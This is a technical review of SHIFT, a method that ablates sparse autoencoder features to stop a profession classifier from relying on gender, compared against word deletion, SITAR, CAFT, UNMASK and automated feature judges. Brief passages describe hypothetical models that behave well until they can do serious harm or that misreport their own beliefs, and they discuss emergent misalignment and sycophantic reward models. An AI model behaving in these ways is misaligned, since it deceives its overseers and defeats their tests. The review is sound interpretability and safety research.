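The model has too many features for anyone to inspect them all. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia's input embeddings and at three points in each of its six layers. The 16 SAEs that cover the part of the model feeding the classifier have 32,768 features each, or about 524,000 in total, although many of these rarely or never activate. SHIFT first ranks the features by how much each one affects the classifier, so a person only has to inspect the highest-ranked ones.

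The ranking uses a feature's indirect effect, which is the change in some measure m when the feature is switched off:

IE(m; a; x) = m(x | do(a = 0)) − m(x)

Here x is a biography and a is the feature's activity on it. do(a = 0) means running the model with that activity forced to zero. For m, Marks and colleagues suggest −log C(y|x), where C(y|x) is the probability the classifier gives to the correct profession. This is the classifier's ordinary loss, so a positive indirect effect means the feature was helping the classifier.

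Computing this exactly would take a separate run of the model for every feature on every biography. The usual shortcut is to assume that m changes in a straight line as the activity falls to zero:

ÎE = (∂m/∂a) · (0 − a)

A single backward pass through the network gives the slope ∂m/∂a for all the features at once. The shortcut fails when the slope changes along the way, so Marks and colleagues used a more expensive version that averages the slope at ten activity levels:

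ÎE = (1/10) · Σ (∂m/∂a, measured at activity αa) · (0 − a), for α = 0, 0.1, …, 0.9

In an invented example, suppose a feature has activity 2 on a biography and is the only contributor to the classifier's score for the correct profession, adding 1.5 per unit of activity. The score is then 3, the probability of the correct answer is 95%, and the loss is 0.05. Without the feature, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69, so the true indirect effect is 0.64. The one-slope shortcut gives only 0.14, because small changes in the score barely change the loss when the probability is already 95%. The ten-point version gives 0.71. In the real model, Marks and colleagues found that the shortcut was accurate for most features but underestimated the effects of some in the earliest layers.

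They then summed each feature's scores over all the words in a biography, averaged the sums over biographies, and kept the 67 features whose average was above 0.1 in absolute value.

A lower threshold would have given the person a longer list of features to inspect. In separate experiments on grammar, Marks and colleagues chose thresholds by hand to keep the number of features manageable. They do not explain why they used 0.1 here.

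Scoring requires no new labels, because it uses the professions already attached to the training biographies. For the same reason, it cannot separate the cue from the intended property. A feature that detects "she" and one that detects "nurse" both lower the loss on the ambiguous set, so both can rank highly.

### Judging the features

For each of the 67 features, Marks and colleagues looked at the passages and words that activated it most strongly. The passages came from The Pile, a large general collection of text, rather than the biographies. The researchers also looked at which words the language model became more or less likely to produce when they ablated the feature.

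The researchers ablated a feature that responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept another that responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). In all, they judged 55 features irrelevant and kept 12. Many of the 67 features detected gendered pronouns or names, while a few detected material about nursing, science or academia.

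Marks and colleagues also tried to run SHIFT on single neurons but gave up because they could not tell what the neurons did. One typical neuron responded to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to any word in a sentence containing capital letters or numbers. It is hard to say whether a neuron like that has more to do with gender or with profession.

Ratings from other people support this. Marks and colleagues recruited raters from an online group of machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, and asked them to score how interpretable various units were from 0 to 100:

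| Units rated | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Most important for a grammar task | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Most important for the profession classifier | 36.0 | 81.5 |

The raters judged whether a unit was understandable and did not help decide which features to ablate. Their scores suggest that the profession classifier was an unusually easy case. Features that detect "he" or a woman's name are easy to recognise. If a task's important features were more like those in the grammar experiment, each judgment would probably take longer and people would make more mistakes.

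### Results for Pythia-70M

Marks and colleagues set the 55 features to zero and measured the classifier's accuracy again. They then retrained its linear part on the ambiguous set, using activations from the ablated model. The table compares SHIFT with several other classifiers. All accuracies are measured on the balanced set. A gender accuracy near 50% means that a classifier's answers no longer depend on gender.

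| Method | Balanced-set labels used | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | None | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 random features ablated | None | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | None | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | None | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | None | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Neuron skyline | Gender | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
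| Feature skyline | Gender | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Oracle | Profession | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The oracle is a classifier trained directly on the balanced set. SHIFT with retraining matches it on average accuracy and comes within three points on the worst group. Marks and colleagues do not report how many biographies each group contains or how much the results vary between runs, so it is unclear whether that gap is more than noise.

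Gender still predicts profession in the ambiguous set, so retraining on it could have made the classifier rely on gender again if gender information had remained easy to read from the activations. Gender accuracy instead fell slightly, from 54.0% to 52.0%.

Concept bottleneck probing is the strongest competing method that uses no labels from the balanced set. Marks and colleagues adapted it from earlier work on medical images. They chose 20 words related to the task, ten about medicine, such as "triage" and "clinic", and ten about academia, such as "tenure" and "dissertation". Each word has a vector inside the language model. The method measures how similar a biography's activations are to each of the 20 vectors and trains a linear classifier on those 20 similarities alone.

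The person therefore describes the intended property and never has to consider the cue. The method requires no feature inspection or SAEs. It trains its classifier on the ambiguous set after restricting the inputs, so it is best compared with SHIFT after retraining, which had a worst-group accuracy 21 points higher.

### What the controls say about human judgment

Ablating random features had almost no effect. Marks and colleagues rightly take this as evidence that SHIFT depends on properly selected features, but the control does not isolate the effect of the human judgments. Any 55 features drawn from the list of 67 would include at least 43 of the 55 that they judged irrelevant, and ablating those would surely have changed the classifier. The random features must have come from the much larger pool of unscored ones, so the control tests the scoring and the judging together.

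A better test of the judging would be to ablate random subsets of the 67 features, or all of them, but Marks and colleagues report neither. Ablating all 67 and retraining would be especially informative because it requires no judgments.

The two skylines are reference points that use labels SHIFT does not have. For the feature skyline, Marks and colleagues used gender labels on the balanced set to find the 55 features on the list that contributed most to gender accuracy, and ablated them. SHIFT matched this skyline's average accuracy of 88.5% and had higher worst-group accuracy, at 76.0% compared with 62.9%. Marks and colleagues conclude that human judgment picked the best features to remove, or nearly the best.

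This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Both methods remove 55 features from the same list of 67, so their choices had to overlap on at least 43, and two fairly different ways of choosing could produce similar averages. The skyline also isn't a true upper limit, because it ranks features by their effect on gender accuracy without checking how useful they are for identifying the profession, and it removes 55 features because the human judges did.

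The skyline's worst-group accuracy of 62.9% also conflicts with the rest of its row. By the formula above, a profession accuracy of 88.5% and a gender accuracy of 54.3% imply an average accuracy of 84.2% on female professors and male nurses. If one of those groups were at 62.9%, the other would have to be above 105%. The other two groups average 92.8%, so neither of them can be at 62.9%. The three figures therefore cannot all describe one classifier on one dataset with equal-sized groups. If the profession and gender accuracies are right, the skyline's worst-group accuracy was between 68.4% and 84.2%, and SHIFT's 76.0% may or may not have beaten it.

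The neuron skyline does the same thing with 55 neurons, but sets each to its average activity instead of zero. It did much worse than SHIFT even though it used gender labels. Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons most involved in detecting gender also help to identify the profession. The limit of 55 may have hurt too. In their grammar experiments, about 100 nodes, mostly SAE features, explained most of Pythia's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. Removing gender from the classifier might also take far more than 55 neurons, although each additional neuron would risk removing information about the profession.

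### Results for Gemma-2-2B

The ICLR 2025 version of the paper repeats the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a model about 30 times larger. Marks and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for this model, so they did not have to train their own. The list had 46 features, and they judged 43 irrelevant.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
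| 43 random features ablated | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 90.2% | 50.1% | 86.7% |
| SHIFT | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Neuron skyline | 65.1% | 84.3% | 5.6% |
| Feature skyline | 80.8% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| Oracle | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

The final result is again close to the oracle, but far more of the improvement came from retraining. Before retraining, SHIFT had removed the classifier's dependence on gender but left it poor at classifying professions. Accuracy on female professors and male nurses averaged 74.5%, with the worst group at 50.0%, so one of these two groups was at about 50% and the other at about 99%. We would expect this if ablation had made the classifier predict one of the two professions far too often, which retraining the linear part can easily correct.

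A developer without any balanced data would have noticed this problem, because average accuracy on male professors and female nurses fell from 99.6% to 77.5%, and the ambiguous set contains plenty of both. The decision to retrain therefore needed no extra labels. However, the developer could not have used the ambiguous set to tell whether the retrained classifier had gone back to using gender.

On Gemma, the feature skyline beat human judgment before retraining by 4.8 points on average and 6.7 on the worst group. Each removed 43 of the same 46 features, so the two choices differed by at most three. Retraining then raised SHIFT's worst-group accuracy by 43 points, but Marks and colleagues do not report a retrained skyline. The comparison before retraining is therefore a poor guide to which choice would have produced the better final classifier.

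Concept bottleneck probing also did much better on Gemma. SHIFT's lead on the worst group shrank from 21 points to 6, while the human input to concept bottleneck probing was still a list of 20 words. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but if the pattern held for larger models, the case for inspecting features would depend on tasks where the intended property is hard to describe with keywords.

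Marks and colleagues did not inspect the Gemma features that were active mainly on the special marker that opens every text. These features can strongly affect the model's output, but their activity does not reveal what they do. The team also did not ablate them or include them in the feature skyline, and does not report how many there were. Leaving them alone did no visible harm here, but in another model a feature of this kind could carry the cue, and inspection would not reveal it.

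### Counting the human input

Marks and colleagues stress that they interpreted the features without additional labelled data or even additional unlabelled biographies. This is true of the repair itself, and the table lists it alongside the other kinds of input.

| Kind of input | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| New class labels | None | None |
| Group labels for fitting | None | None |
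| Group labels for tuning | None for SHIFT's own settings | None for SHIFT's own settings, but the balanced set determined which layer the classifier reads |
| Feature judgments | 67 | 46 |
| Labelled examples for interpreting or choosing features | None, but an unreported number of unlabelled passages | The same |
| Prior knowledge of the cue | The judges knew it was gender | The same |
| One-off assets | 19 SAEs, each trained on about 2 billion tokens of text | Public SAEs |

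The judgments are the largest direct use of human effort, but their number alone is a poor measure of it. Each one meant reading several passages, looking at lists of affected words, and deciding what they had in common. Marks and colleagues do not report how many passages they read per feature or how long they took. At one minute per feature, the 67 judgments would take a little over an hour. At five minutes, they would take about five and a half hours, which is enough time to label the gender of many biographies.

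The researchers judged the features themselves. They write that "we manually interpret each feature", but don't say how many of them did so, whether more than one person judged each feature, or how often they disagreed. They acknowledge that labels may vary between annotators and tasks. Later variants of SHIFT replace these judges with labels or a language model.

A count of human supervision should also include the judges' expertise. The judges had designed the method and trained the Pythia SAEs, and they were used to reading features. Even the outside raters were machine learning researchers, and Marks and colleagues expect that a random sample of people would have given more variable answers. They also noticed that raters tended to describe features by topic and overlook grammatical patterns. Someone without the judges' background might need training to judge features equally well, which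 would add a one-off effort.

### What the judges knew about gender

Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove unintended signals without knowing in advance what they are. This is possible in principle because a person judges whether each feature is relevant to the task. Someone who had not considered gender beforehand could see a feature that detects "she" and decide that pronouns should not affect whether a person is classified as a nurse.

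The experiment did not test that, however. The researchers had built the ambiguous set around gender, so they knew the cue before they looked at any features. In their conference talk, the instruction for this step was to "ablate features that seem related to gender". Judging whether a feature seems related to gender is easier than judging whether it is relevant to the profession, and it requires already knowing that gender is the cue.

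Knowing that gender was the unwanted cue probably made little difference for most of the features. Pronouns and first names are conspicuous, and most people would guess what the classifier was doing after seeing a dozen such features in a row. The knowledge would matter more for features with mixed or unclear meanings. For example, a judge who knows that gender is the problem would probably ablate a feature that responds to mentions of family life, while a judge who knows only that the task is to separate nurses from professors might keep it or be unsure.

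A judge who doesn't know the cue still needs to know what the developers want. Most nurses are women, so gender carries some information about profession, and someone asked which features help predict profession could reasonably keep the pronouns. The instruction to ignore such evidence is therefore part of the supervision, though people tend to overlook it because it is so short.

A direct test would take little work. Researchers could give the 67 features to several people who knew only the two professions and compare their choices with the original ones. Marks and colleagues do not report such a test, so their result shows only that people who know the cue can find and remove it by reading features. Those people could also use simpler methods, such as deleting gendered words from the biographies before training, which *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* tried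 on the same task.

### Settings chosen with the balanced set

Marks and colleagues say that they never tuned SHIFT's settings for performance on the balanced set, but they did use that set for one decision, which layer of Gemma the classifier reads. For Pythia, they chose the layer by the classifier's accuracy on held-out ambiguous biographies. Many Gemma layers did equally well by that measure, so they picked the one from which the original classifier generalised worst to the balanced set. They say they wanted a test with as much room for improvement as possible.

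That choice inflates SHIFT's improvement, though it doesn't obviously raise SHIFT's final accuracy and may even have made the repair harder. The original classifier's worst-group accuracy of 18.2% comes from a search for a bad layer. A developer who picked one of the equally accurate layers at random would usually have started with a higher worst-group accuracy. For Gemma, comparing SHIFT with the oracle is more informative than comparing it with the original classifier.

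The 2024 version of the paper describes a smaller use of balanced data. Marks and colleagues compared ways of building the Pythia classifier, such as averaging over all the words or using only the last one, by the performance of both the original classifier and the oracle, which depends on labels from the balanced set. They state that they did not choose these settings to favour SHIFT, and the differences they mention are slight.

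Sparse Feature Circuits adjusted the word vectors for concept bottleneck probing in the way that gave "stronger performance", but does not specify which data this was measured on. If it was the balanced set, group labels gave concept bottleneck probing some help that SHIFT did not have.

### SAEs and the missing comparison

The SAEs needed no human annotation, and a team could reuse the same 19 to repair any number of classifiers built on Pythia-70M, making only new judgments for each one. If a model has no public SAEs, the team would have to train them before the first repair.

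Marks and colleagues do not compare SHIFT with a method that uses only a small number of labels. The oracle trains on the full balanced set, and both skylines use gender labels on it, so the results do not show how well a developer could do with, say, 67 labelled biographies that included some male nurses and female professors. A developer who had unlabelled biographies of male nurses could use a method such as DivDis, and might find that labelling a few of them took less time than reading 67 features. Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT for developers who have no such biographies and therefore cannot use that option.

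## Deleting gendered words: how much came from already knowing the cue

Someone who knows that a profession classifier relies on gender can delete words such as "she" and "Mr" from the biographies before training, without looking inside the model. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, an early 2025 post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), reports that this works about as well as SHIFT. Sam Marks, the first author of the SHIFT paper, accepted the result, and people then argued about what inspecting features is good for.

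### Ten features that respond to single words

The 55 features that Marks and colleagues ablated in Pythia include 10 from the SAE on the model's input embeddings. An embedding is the vector that the model looks up for each word, or piece of a word, before any layer combines information from different words. A feature at this point can depend only on the word itself, so ablating it is much like editing the word out of the text. The post gives results for these 10 features and the other 45 separately:

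| Features ablated | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| 10 at the embeddings | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| 45 elsewhere in the model | 84% | 58.5% |

The original classifier had 61.9% accuracy and 24.4% on the worst group, so ablating only the 10 word-level features gives about nine-tenths of the gain on both measures. Ablating only the other 45 also gives most of the gain in average accuracy, so the two sets are largely redundant. Accuracy after ablating the 45 is low mainly on one group. If the four groups are equal in size, the remaining three average 92.5% with the 45 ablated and 90.0% with the 10 ablated.

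Word-level features are therefore enough for this task, though SHIFT can still work fairly well without them. Marks calls the results without embedding features "very weak evidence" that SHIFT would work more generally. A feature in a later layer may still respond to little more than the word "she".

### Deleting the words

The post's more direct test deletes pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered honorifics, then trains a new linear classifier on the ambiguous set. With activations from layer 1 of Pythia, the classifier reached 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% on the worst group, compared with 93.1% and 89.0% for SHIFT with retraining.

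The task hardly needs a language model. A classifier trained on the ambiguous set after gendered words were deleted, using only the averaged embeddings of a different model, reached 92.7% on balanced data. An oracle trained on the original balanced data reached 89% in the same run.

Word deletion did less well at layer 4, the layer that Marks and colleagues used. Its accuracy there was 86.5%, 6.6 points below SHIFT with retraining, probably partly because the list of deleted words was short. The post quotes a nurse's biography that says "Alison is the mother of two", and the deletion would leave both "Alison" and "mother" in place. By layer 4, the model has had more layers in which to combine such clues. Marks and colleagues found features for gendered names while reading through their list and could ablate them, so inspection probably helped by showing where else the cue appeared. Adding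 names and family words to the deletion list would also take little work and might close the gap.

The choice of layer is also an input. It changed accuracy on balanced biographies by 7.2 points, but a developer with only the ambiguous set would probably have seen near-perfect accuracy at both layers. The post gives no reason for using layer 1. If results on the balanced set prompted the choice, word deletion relied on group labels for tuning, as did Marks and colleagues' choice of a Gemma layer.

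### Prior knowledge as a cost

SHIFT and word deletion both start from the knowledge that gender is the unwanted cue. The SHIFT judges applied that knowledge to 67 features. Word deletion needs only a list of pronouns and honorifics, which takes a few minutes to write and requires no SAE. A fair baseline for feature inspection is the best result the same person could get from the same knowledge by other means.

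In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, a post from 31 March 2025, Marks writes that concept bottleneck probing was the only reasonable baseline his team could think of. He adds that a method should have to beat the best existing baseline, even if the method's inventors don't know about it.

The same word list could also be used to swap gendered words instead of deleting them. Changing "she" to "he" throughout a female nurse's biography produces a rough biography of a male nurse, and the profession label stays the same. Swapping a few dozen word pairs would create examples for both groups missing from the training set, so methods that need minority examples could then be used.

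To repair a spurious correlation, a person has to name the cue and then turn that name into something a program can act on. For gender in short biographies, this takes a list of words. For the backgrounds in Waterbirds, Roder and Schweighofer needed people to mark 287 images. For a difference between two hospitals' scanners, there may be nothing a person could mark. Inspecting features can help most when a cue is easy to name but hard to remove from the input, because the model may already represent it separately. Bias in Bios can't test this, because most of the gender information in a biography is easy to delete.

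The post reaches a similar conclusion about its own evidence. It does not treat the result as a sign that SHIFT is a bad method, only that Bias in Bios is too simple to test it. The experiments cover Pythia and not Gemma, although the post expects the criticism to apply to both. It suggests trying SHIFT on tasks where no list of words would help, such as detecting deception or making a reward model less sycophantic. (A reward model scores another model's answers during training, and a sycophantic one favours answers that flatter the user.)

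In his comment on the post, Marks separates the question of whether SHIFT works as intended from whether it does better than simpler methods. It did work as intended, since the retrained classifier did not go back to using gender. But the word-deletion result shows that it did not do better than simpler methods on this task.

Marks also warns that SHIFT might work on Bias in Bios only because it amounts to deleting gendered words, in which case it could fail wherever deletion fails. He therefore rejects the defence that deletion would obviously fail on other tasks while SHIFT would not. His later post compares this with saliency maps, which are supposed to show which parts of an image a network used, but which looked just as convincing for networks with random weights. He writes that he will worry that SHIFT is "fancy token deletion" until someone finds a task where it succeeds and deletion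 fails.

### Whether developers can create the missing data

On 28 March 2025, Marks commented on a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team about giving SAEs lower priority. He was not sure that SHIFT's Bias in Bios experiment showed that interpretability helps discover spurious correlations. He was impressed that, once the correlation is known, SHIFT lets a person remove it without labelled data that isolates gender. He thought most of the value of interpretability lay in situations of this kind. In a footnote, he said the word-deletion result made him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder tasks, but he did not think it undermined the general argument.

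(His comment on the replication does mention, as a minor advantage, that SHIFT can expose a correlation nobody has noticed. The experiment did not test this.)

Another commenter did not expect the problem to arise in practice if developers could put significant effort into creating the data, since they would presumably also put significant effort into interpretability.

This is an argument for a matched budget, and on Bias in Bios it clearly succeeds. Repairing the Pythia classifier took 19 SAEs and 67 judgments by experienced researchers, who could have written or collected many biographies of male nurses in that time. Marks concedes the point in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*. He distinguishes a "fair fight", in which every method gets the same materials, from a "no holds barred" contest, in which competitors may also collect or synthesise data that isolates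 gender. He writes that SHIFT would "most certainly" lose the second contest on this task. He recommends fair fights because he wants to know whether researchers' insights into a model are real, which a toy problem can show. A developer who only wants to repair a classifier has no reason to rule out collecting data.

### When people can write the counterexamples

Text is the easiest case because a person or a language model can rewrite almost any example with the cue changed. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, studied a related approach, consistency training, which teaches a model to answer the same way with and without a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". They trained two language models with four versions of the method, and every version made the hint less effective.

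The fix usually had a large effect when the hint came before the answer options, as in the training prompts, and a much smaller effect when the hint came after them. Correct hints also lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Written pairs remove a cue mainly in the form that the writer gave it, much as the list of pronouns missed "Alison". A feature that responds to every form of the cue would not have this weakness, so inspection could be useful even where data is easy to write.

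The two sides of the argument give similar practical advice. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks says that developers outside research should usually try harder to get better data before turning to interpretability, because getting better data is often simpler.

### When they cannot

The same post gives a medical example of data that is hard to collect. All the chest X-rays showing pneumonia come from hospital A and all those without it come from hospital B, so the classifier learns to tell the hospitals apart. Marks suggests that fixing the data might mean moving sick patients between hospitals. It may be easier than that, since hospital A has presumably also X-rayed people without pneumonia. But if those images are unavailable, labelling the existing ones won't help.

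The same gap in the data makes the features harder to judge. Suppose one feature responds to hospital A's scanner. A radiologist who looks at the X-rays that activate it most strongly will see pneumonia in every one, and may reasonably conclude that the feature detects pneumonia. The SHIFT judges avoided this problem because they read passages from The Pile, which is full of women who aren't nurses. Although they had no labelled biographies that separated gender from profession, they had almost unlimited unlabelled text that did. The radiologist would likewise need X-rays from other hospitals. A developer with those X-rays could also try DivDis.

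Marks gives two more examples, both about advanced AI systems, where more effort on data might not help at all. One is a model that behaves well until it is certain that it has a real opportunity to do serious harm. Developers can write test scenarios, but the model may misbehave only when it sees evidence that they cannot fake. The other is a model that reports what it thinks people believe instead of what it believes. Developers can easily find questions on which the two differ, but by assumption they can't tell which of them the model is reporting.

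These examples are a better answer to the commenter's objection than the X-rays are, because they don't depend on the price of data. They are also much harder for the inspector, who would have to recognise something far less obvious than a pronoun to separate a model's own beliefs from its idea of the user's beliefs.

### Training with no minority examples and no named cue

Feature inspection is less distinctive because other methods can also repair a classifier without minority examples. Methods that paste birds onto new backgrounds can do this, as can counterfactual distillation, in which someone judges generated images. *Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) proposes SITAR, which requires neither minority examples nor anyone to name the cue.

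SITAR first compresses each image into a short list of numbers with an autoencoder that encourages each number to describe a separate property. It then measures how strongly each number correlates with the label:

vⱼ = |corr(μⱼ, y)|

Here μⱼ is the average value that the autoencoder assigns to number j for an image, and y is the label. During training, the method adds noise in proportion to this correlation:

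z̄ⱼ = zⱼ + α vⱼ eⱼ

where zⱼ is the value drawn for number j, eⱼ is random noise with a standard deviation of one, and α sets the overall strength. The classifier has to predict the label from the noisy numbers and give nearly the same output as it does without the noise. For small α, Pal and colleagues show that this penalises the classifier's sensitivity to number j in proportion to α²vⱼ². On coloured digits, the number that controlled colour had a correlation of about 0.72. The penalty on it is about 52 times as strong as on a number with a correlation of 0.1.

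When colour matched the label in every training image, SITAR reached 70.3% on test digits whose colours mostly pointed the wrong way, while plain training and JTT scored 0%. Pal and colleagues also removed both minority groups from the training and validation sets of three image tasks. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Method | CelebA, hair colour (cue: sex) | CelebA, attractiveness (cue: smiling) | Waterbirds |
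|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 27.5% | 15.3% | 23.9% |
| JTT | 26.3% | 20.9% | 18.8% |
| Chroma-VAE | 54.4% | 53.1% | 11.2% |
| SITAR | 58.9% | 61.0% | 31.0% |

Chroma-VAE tries to confine the cue to one part of the compressed image and trains the final classifier on the rest. SITAR has the best score on each task, but its CelebA classifiers are only modestly better than random guessing, which would get about 50% on every group. Its Waterbirds classifier still classifies most images from the worst group by their background.

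Pal and colleagues also report 87.3% on Waterbirds with a pretrained network. They used the standard training set, which includes the minority groups, and chose the model by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so this result is not evidence about training without counterexamples.

SITAR doesn't require anyone to name the cue, because it assumes that the cue correlates with the label more strongly than the intended property does, at least as the autoencoder represents them. The coloured digits met this assumption by construction, because the digit's shape matched the label only 75% of the time. If colour had been the intended property, SITAR would presumably have suppressed it, as environment inference did in Lin and colleagues' experiment.

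In one of their tests, which resembles Marks's hospital example, models learned to detect tumours in tissue images from three hospitals and were tested on images from two others. SITAR reached 83.3% accuracy, compared with 81.6% for plain training, but its standard deviation between runs was 2.1 points. So the alternatives to inspection are still weak for cues that nobody can edit out of the data.

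### Ablating a concept during fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues extended the idea behind SHIFT to fine-tuning in 2025. Their method, concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), is for training data that teaches a language model something unwanted along with the intended task. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes how it works. The developers first fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and record how its activations change. They then look for directions in those changes that correspond to the unwanted concept, by interpreting either the top principal components (the directions along which the changes vary most) or SAE features. Finally, they fine-tune the original model again with those directions removed:

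h ← h − QQᵀh

Here h is the vector of activations at a chosen layer, and the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the unwanted directions. The model has to learn the task without using those directions. In SHIFT, by contrast, the features are switched off after the classifier has learned from the cue.

Marks, a co-author, says the team first used CAFT on multiple-choice questions with a spurious cue, a task he considers only slightly richer than classification. The more demanding application was to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. He reports that a model trained with CAFT learned to write insecure code but was up to ten times less misaligned than with ordinary training.

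This is a better test of inspection than Bias in Bios because the unwanted concept is not a word in the training data, and deleting the insecure code would delete the task. The method doesn't require SAEs, since a person can choose directions from principal components instead. The person supplies judgments about directions and the knowledge of what the model should not learn.

However, a developer can use that knowledge with less work here too. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a method that trains the model on prompts that include an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. The developer has to describe the behaviour in ordinary language but doesn't have to label outputs as good or bad. The paper cites earlier evidence that this prevents emergent misalignment. The instruction plays the same role as the list of gendered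 words in the biography task, so CAFT should have to outperform this baseline.

Comparisons of this kind also have to give each method the same data. *Inoculation Adapters* used CAFT as a baseline and derived CAFT's candidate directions from the separate dataset used to train the paper's own method, keeping the top five principal components at each layer. The paper argues that this is fairer to CAFT, which would otherwise have had only the task data.

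### Finding an unknown cue without reading features

Word deletion only helps someone who already knows which words to delete. The evidence that feature inspection is especially useful for discovering unknown cues is mixed at best. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that SAEs initially looked promising for identifying spurious correlations, but that simple methods without SAEs achieved similar results.

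*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated the search for spurious cues in text classification. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and suggests surface patterns that recur in them but are not logically necessary for the task. It writes each pattern as a short true-or-false test that a program can run, such as whether a sentence contains "never". Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another.

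A pattern can predict the label without the classifier using it, so UNMASK next tests the classifier on examples that have the pattern but not the expected label. If the classifier predicts the expected label unusually often on those examples, a language model rewrites some of the texts to remove the pattern while preserving their meaning for the task, and a second language model checks the rewrites. If the classifier's probability for the expected label falls, UNMASK treats the pattern as a cue the classifier relies on. The true-or-false values then serve as group labels for DFR.

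On MultiNLI, UNMASK kept ten patterns, including the negation words that researchers already knew about. The language model BERT relied on nine of them, and the related model RoBERTa relied on six. One pattern raised the odds of a "contradiction" label about tenfold, but neither model relied on it, so someone who only searched the data for correlations would have wasted effort removing it.

For CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava compared several ways of finding the groups, applying DFR to BERT each time:

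| How the groups were found | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| No groups, plain training | 59.0% |
| Ten words most associated with a label | 64.8% |
| Language model's suggestions, untested | 65.1% |
| Associated words that pass the statistical tests | 68.2% |
| UNMASK | 71.8% |
| Hand-labelled groups, result from the DFR paper | 70.1% |

UNMASK and the hand-labelled groups perform about equally, given a standard deviation of 1.9 points between UNMASK's runs. The benchmark's eight known cues are groups of people. None of them appeared among the ten most associated words, which were all insults. UNMASK's patterns covered six of the eight but missed "male" and "female", which would have been a problem on Bias in Bios, where gender is the known cue.

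The ranking also depends on the repair that follows. With a different debiasing method, the simple word list scored 69.3% and UNMASK 66.0%.

Ravuru and Srivastava describe the pipeline as needing no additional human annotation, which is fair for group labels and feature judgments, but people did contribute in smaller ways. To choose the model that checks the rewrites, the team compared candidates with existing human annotations. They also audited 100 accepted rewrites and found that 94 preserved the correct label. Knowledge of the task also comes from the language models, which are used to identify irrelevant patterns and check whether a rewrite changes the right answer.

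UNMASK can only find cues that a short program can detect in the text, so it would miss differences in topic or style. It also needs counterexamples. In the ambiguous biographies, no professor is a "she", so there would be no examples with an unexpected label to check, and two of DFR's groups would be empty. An optional filter would also discard any pattern that covers nearly a whole class, on the assumption that the pattern defines the class. The rewriting step could still work, because changing "she" to "he" in a nurse's biography would show whether the classifier depends on the pronoun. The rewritten biography would also be an example that the training set lacks.

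## Replacing the human inspector with labels or a language model

Each run of SHIFT requires a person to read a new list of features, which is impractical when comparing dozens of SAEs. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) turned SHIFT into an automatic benchmark by using a language model or a set of labels to choose the features to ablate. They wanted to rank SAEs and say they were not trying to improve on existing ways of removing a concept. Later papers took similar shortcuts and presented the results as evidence that SAEs are useful in practice, so it matters how much supervision the shortcuts use.

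### Scoring a repair

The benchmark repeats the profession experiment and scores a repair by the classifier's accuracy on the balanced set. The score is

S = (A_ablated − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base is the accuracy before ablation, A_ablated is the accuracy after it, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the spurious correlation. A score of 0 means ablation did not help, and a score of 1 means it matched the oracle's accuracy. The Pythia classifier that Marks and colleagues repaired by hand scores (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 26.6/31.1 = 0.86. Their Gemma classifier scores only 8.3/27.3 = 0.30 before retraining.

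The score uses average accuracy, so it can be high even when the classifier still does badly on one group. In Pythia, ablating only the 10 word-level features scores 0.76 and ablating only the other 45 scores 0.71, but the worst-group accuracies differ by almost 14 points.

### A language-model judge or a gender probe

Both automatic methods rank features by their effect on a probe, a linear classifier that reads one property from the model's activations. For a feature with direction d and a probe with weights P, the effect is

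I = (d · P)(ā_pos − ā_neg)

where ā_pos and ā_neg are the feature's average activity on examples with and without the property. Suppose a feature adds 0.5 to a gender probe's score per unit of activity, and its average activity is 2.0 in biographies of women and 0.2 in biographies of men. Its effect is 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9. A feature that is equally active in both gets zero, however strongly the probe responds to it.

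In one method, Karvonen and colleagues rank features by their effect on the biased profession classifier and have Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge which ones are unrelated to the profession. They give the judge the five passages that most activate a feature and the five words the feature makes most likely, and it scores the feature from 0 to 4 on each of several named concepts, including gender. In the other, they train a second probe to predict gender and ablate the features with the largest effect on it. This second method is essentially Marks and colleagues' feature skyline.

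Karvonen and colleagues labelled 60 examples by hand and adjusted the language model's prompt where its ratings differed from their labels. That is nearly as many as the 67 human judgments in the original Pythia repair, although the same prompt can then be used to rate features from any number of SAEs. The prompt also names gender, so it gives the model the same prior information about the cue that the human judges had.

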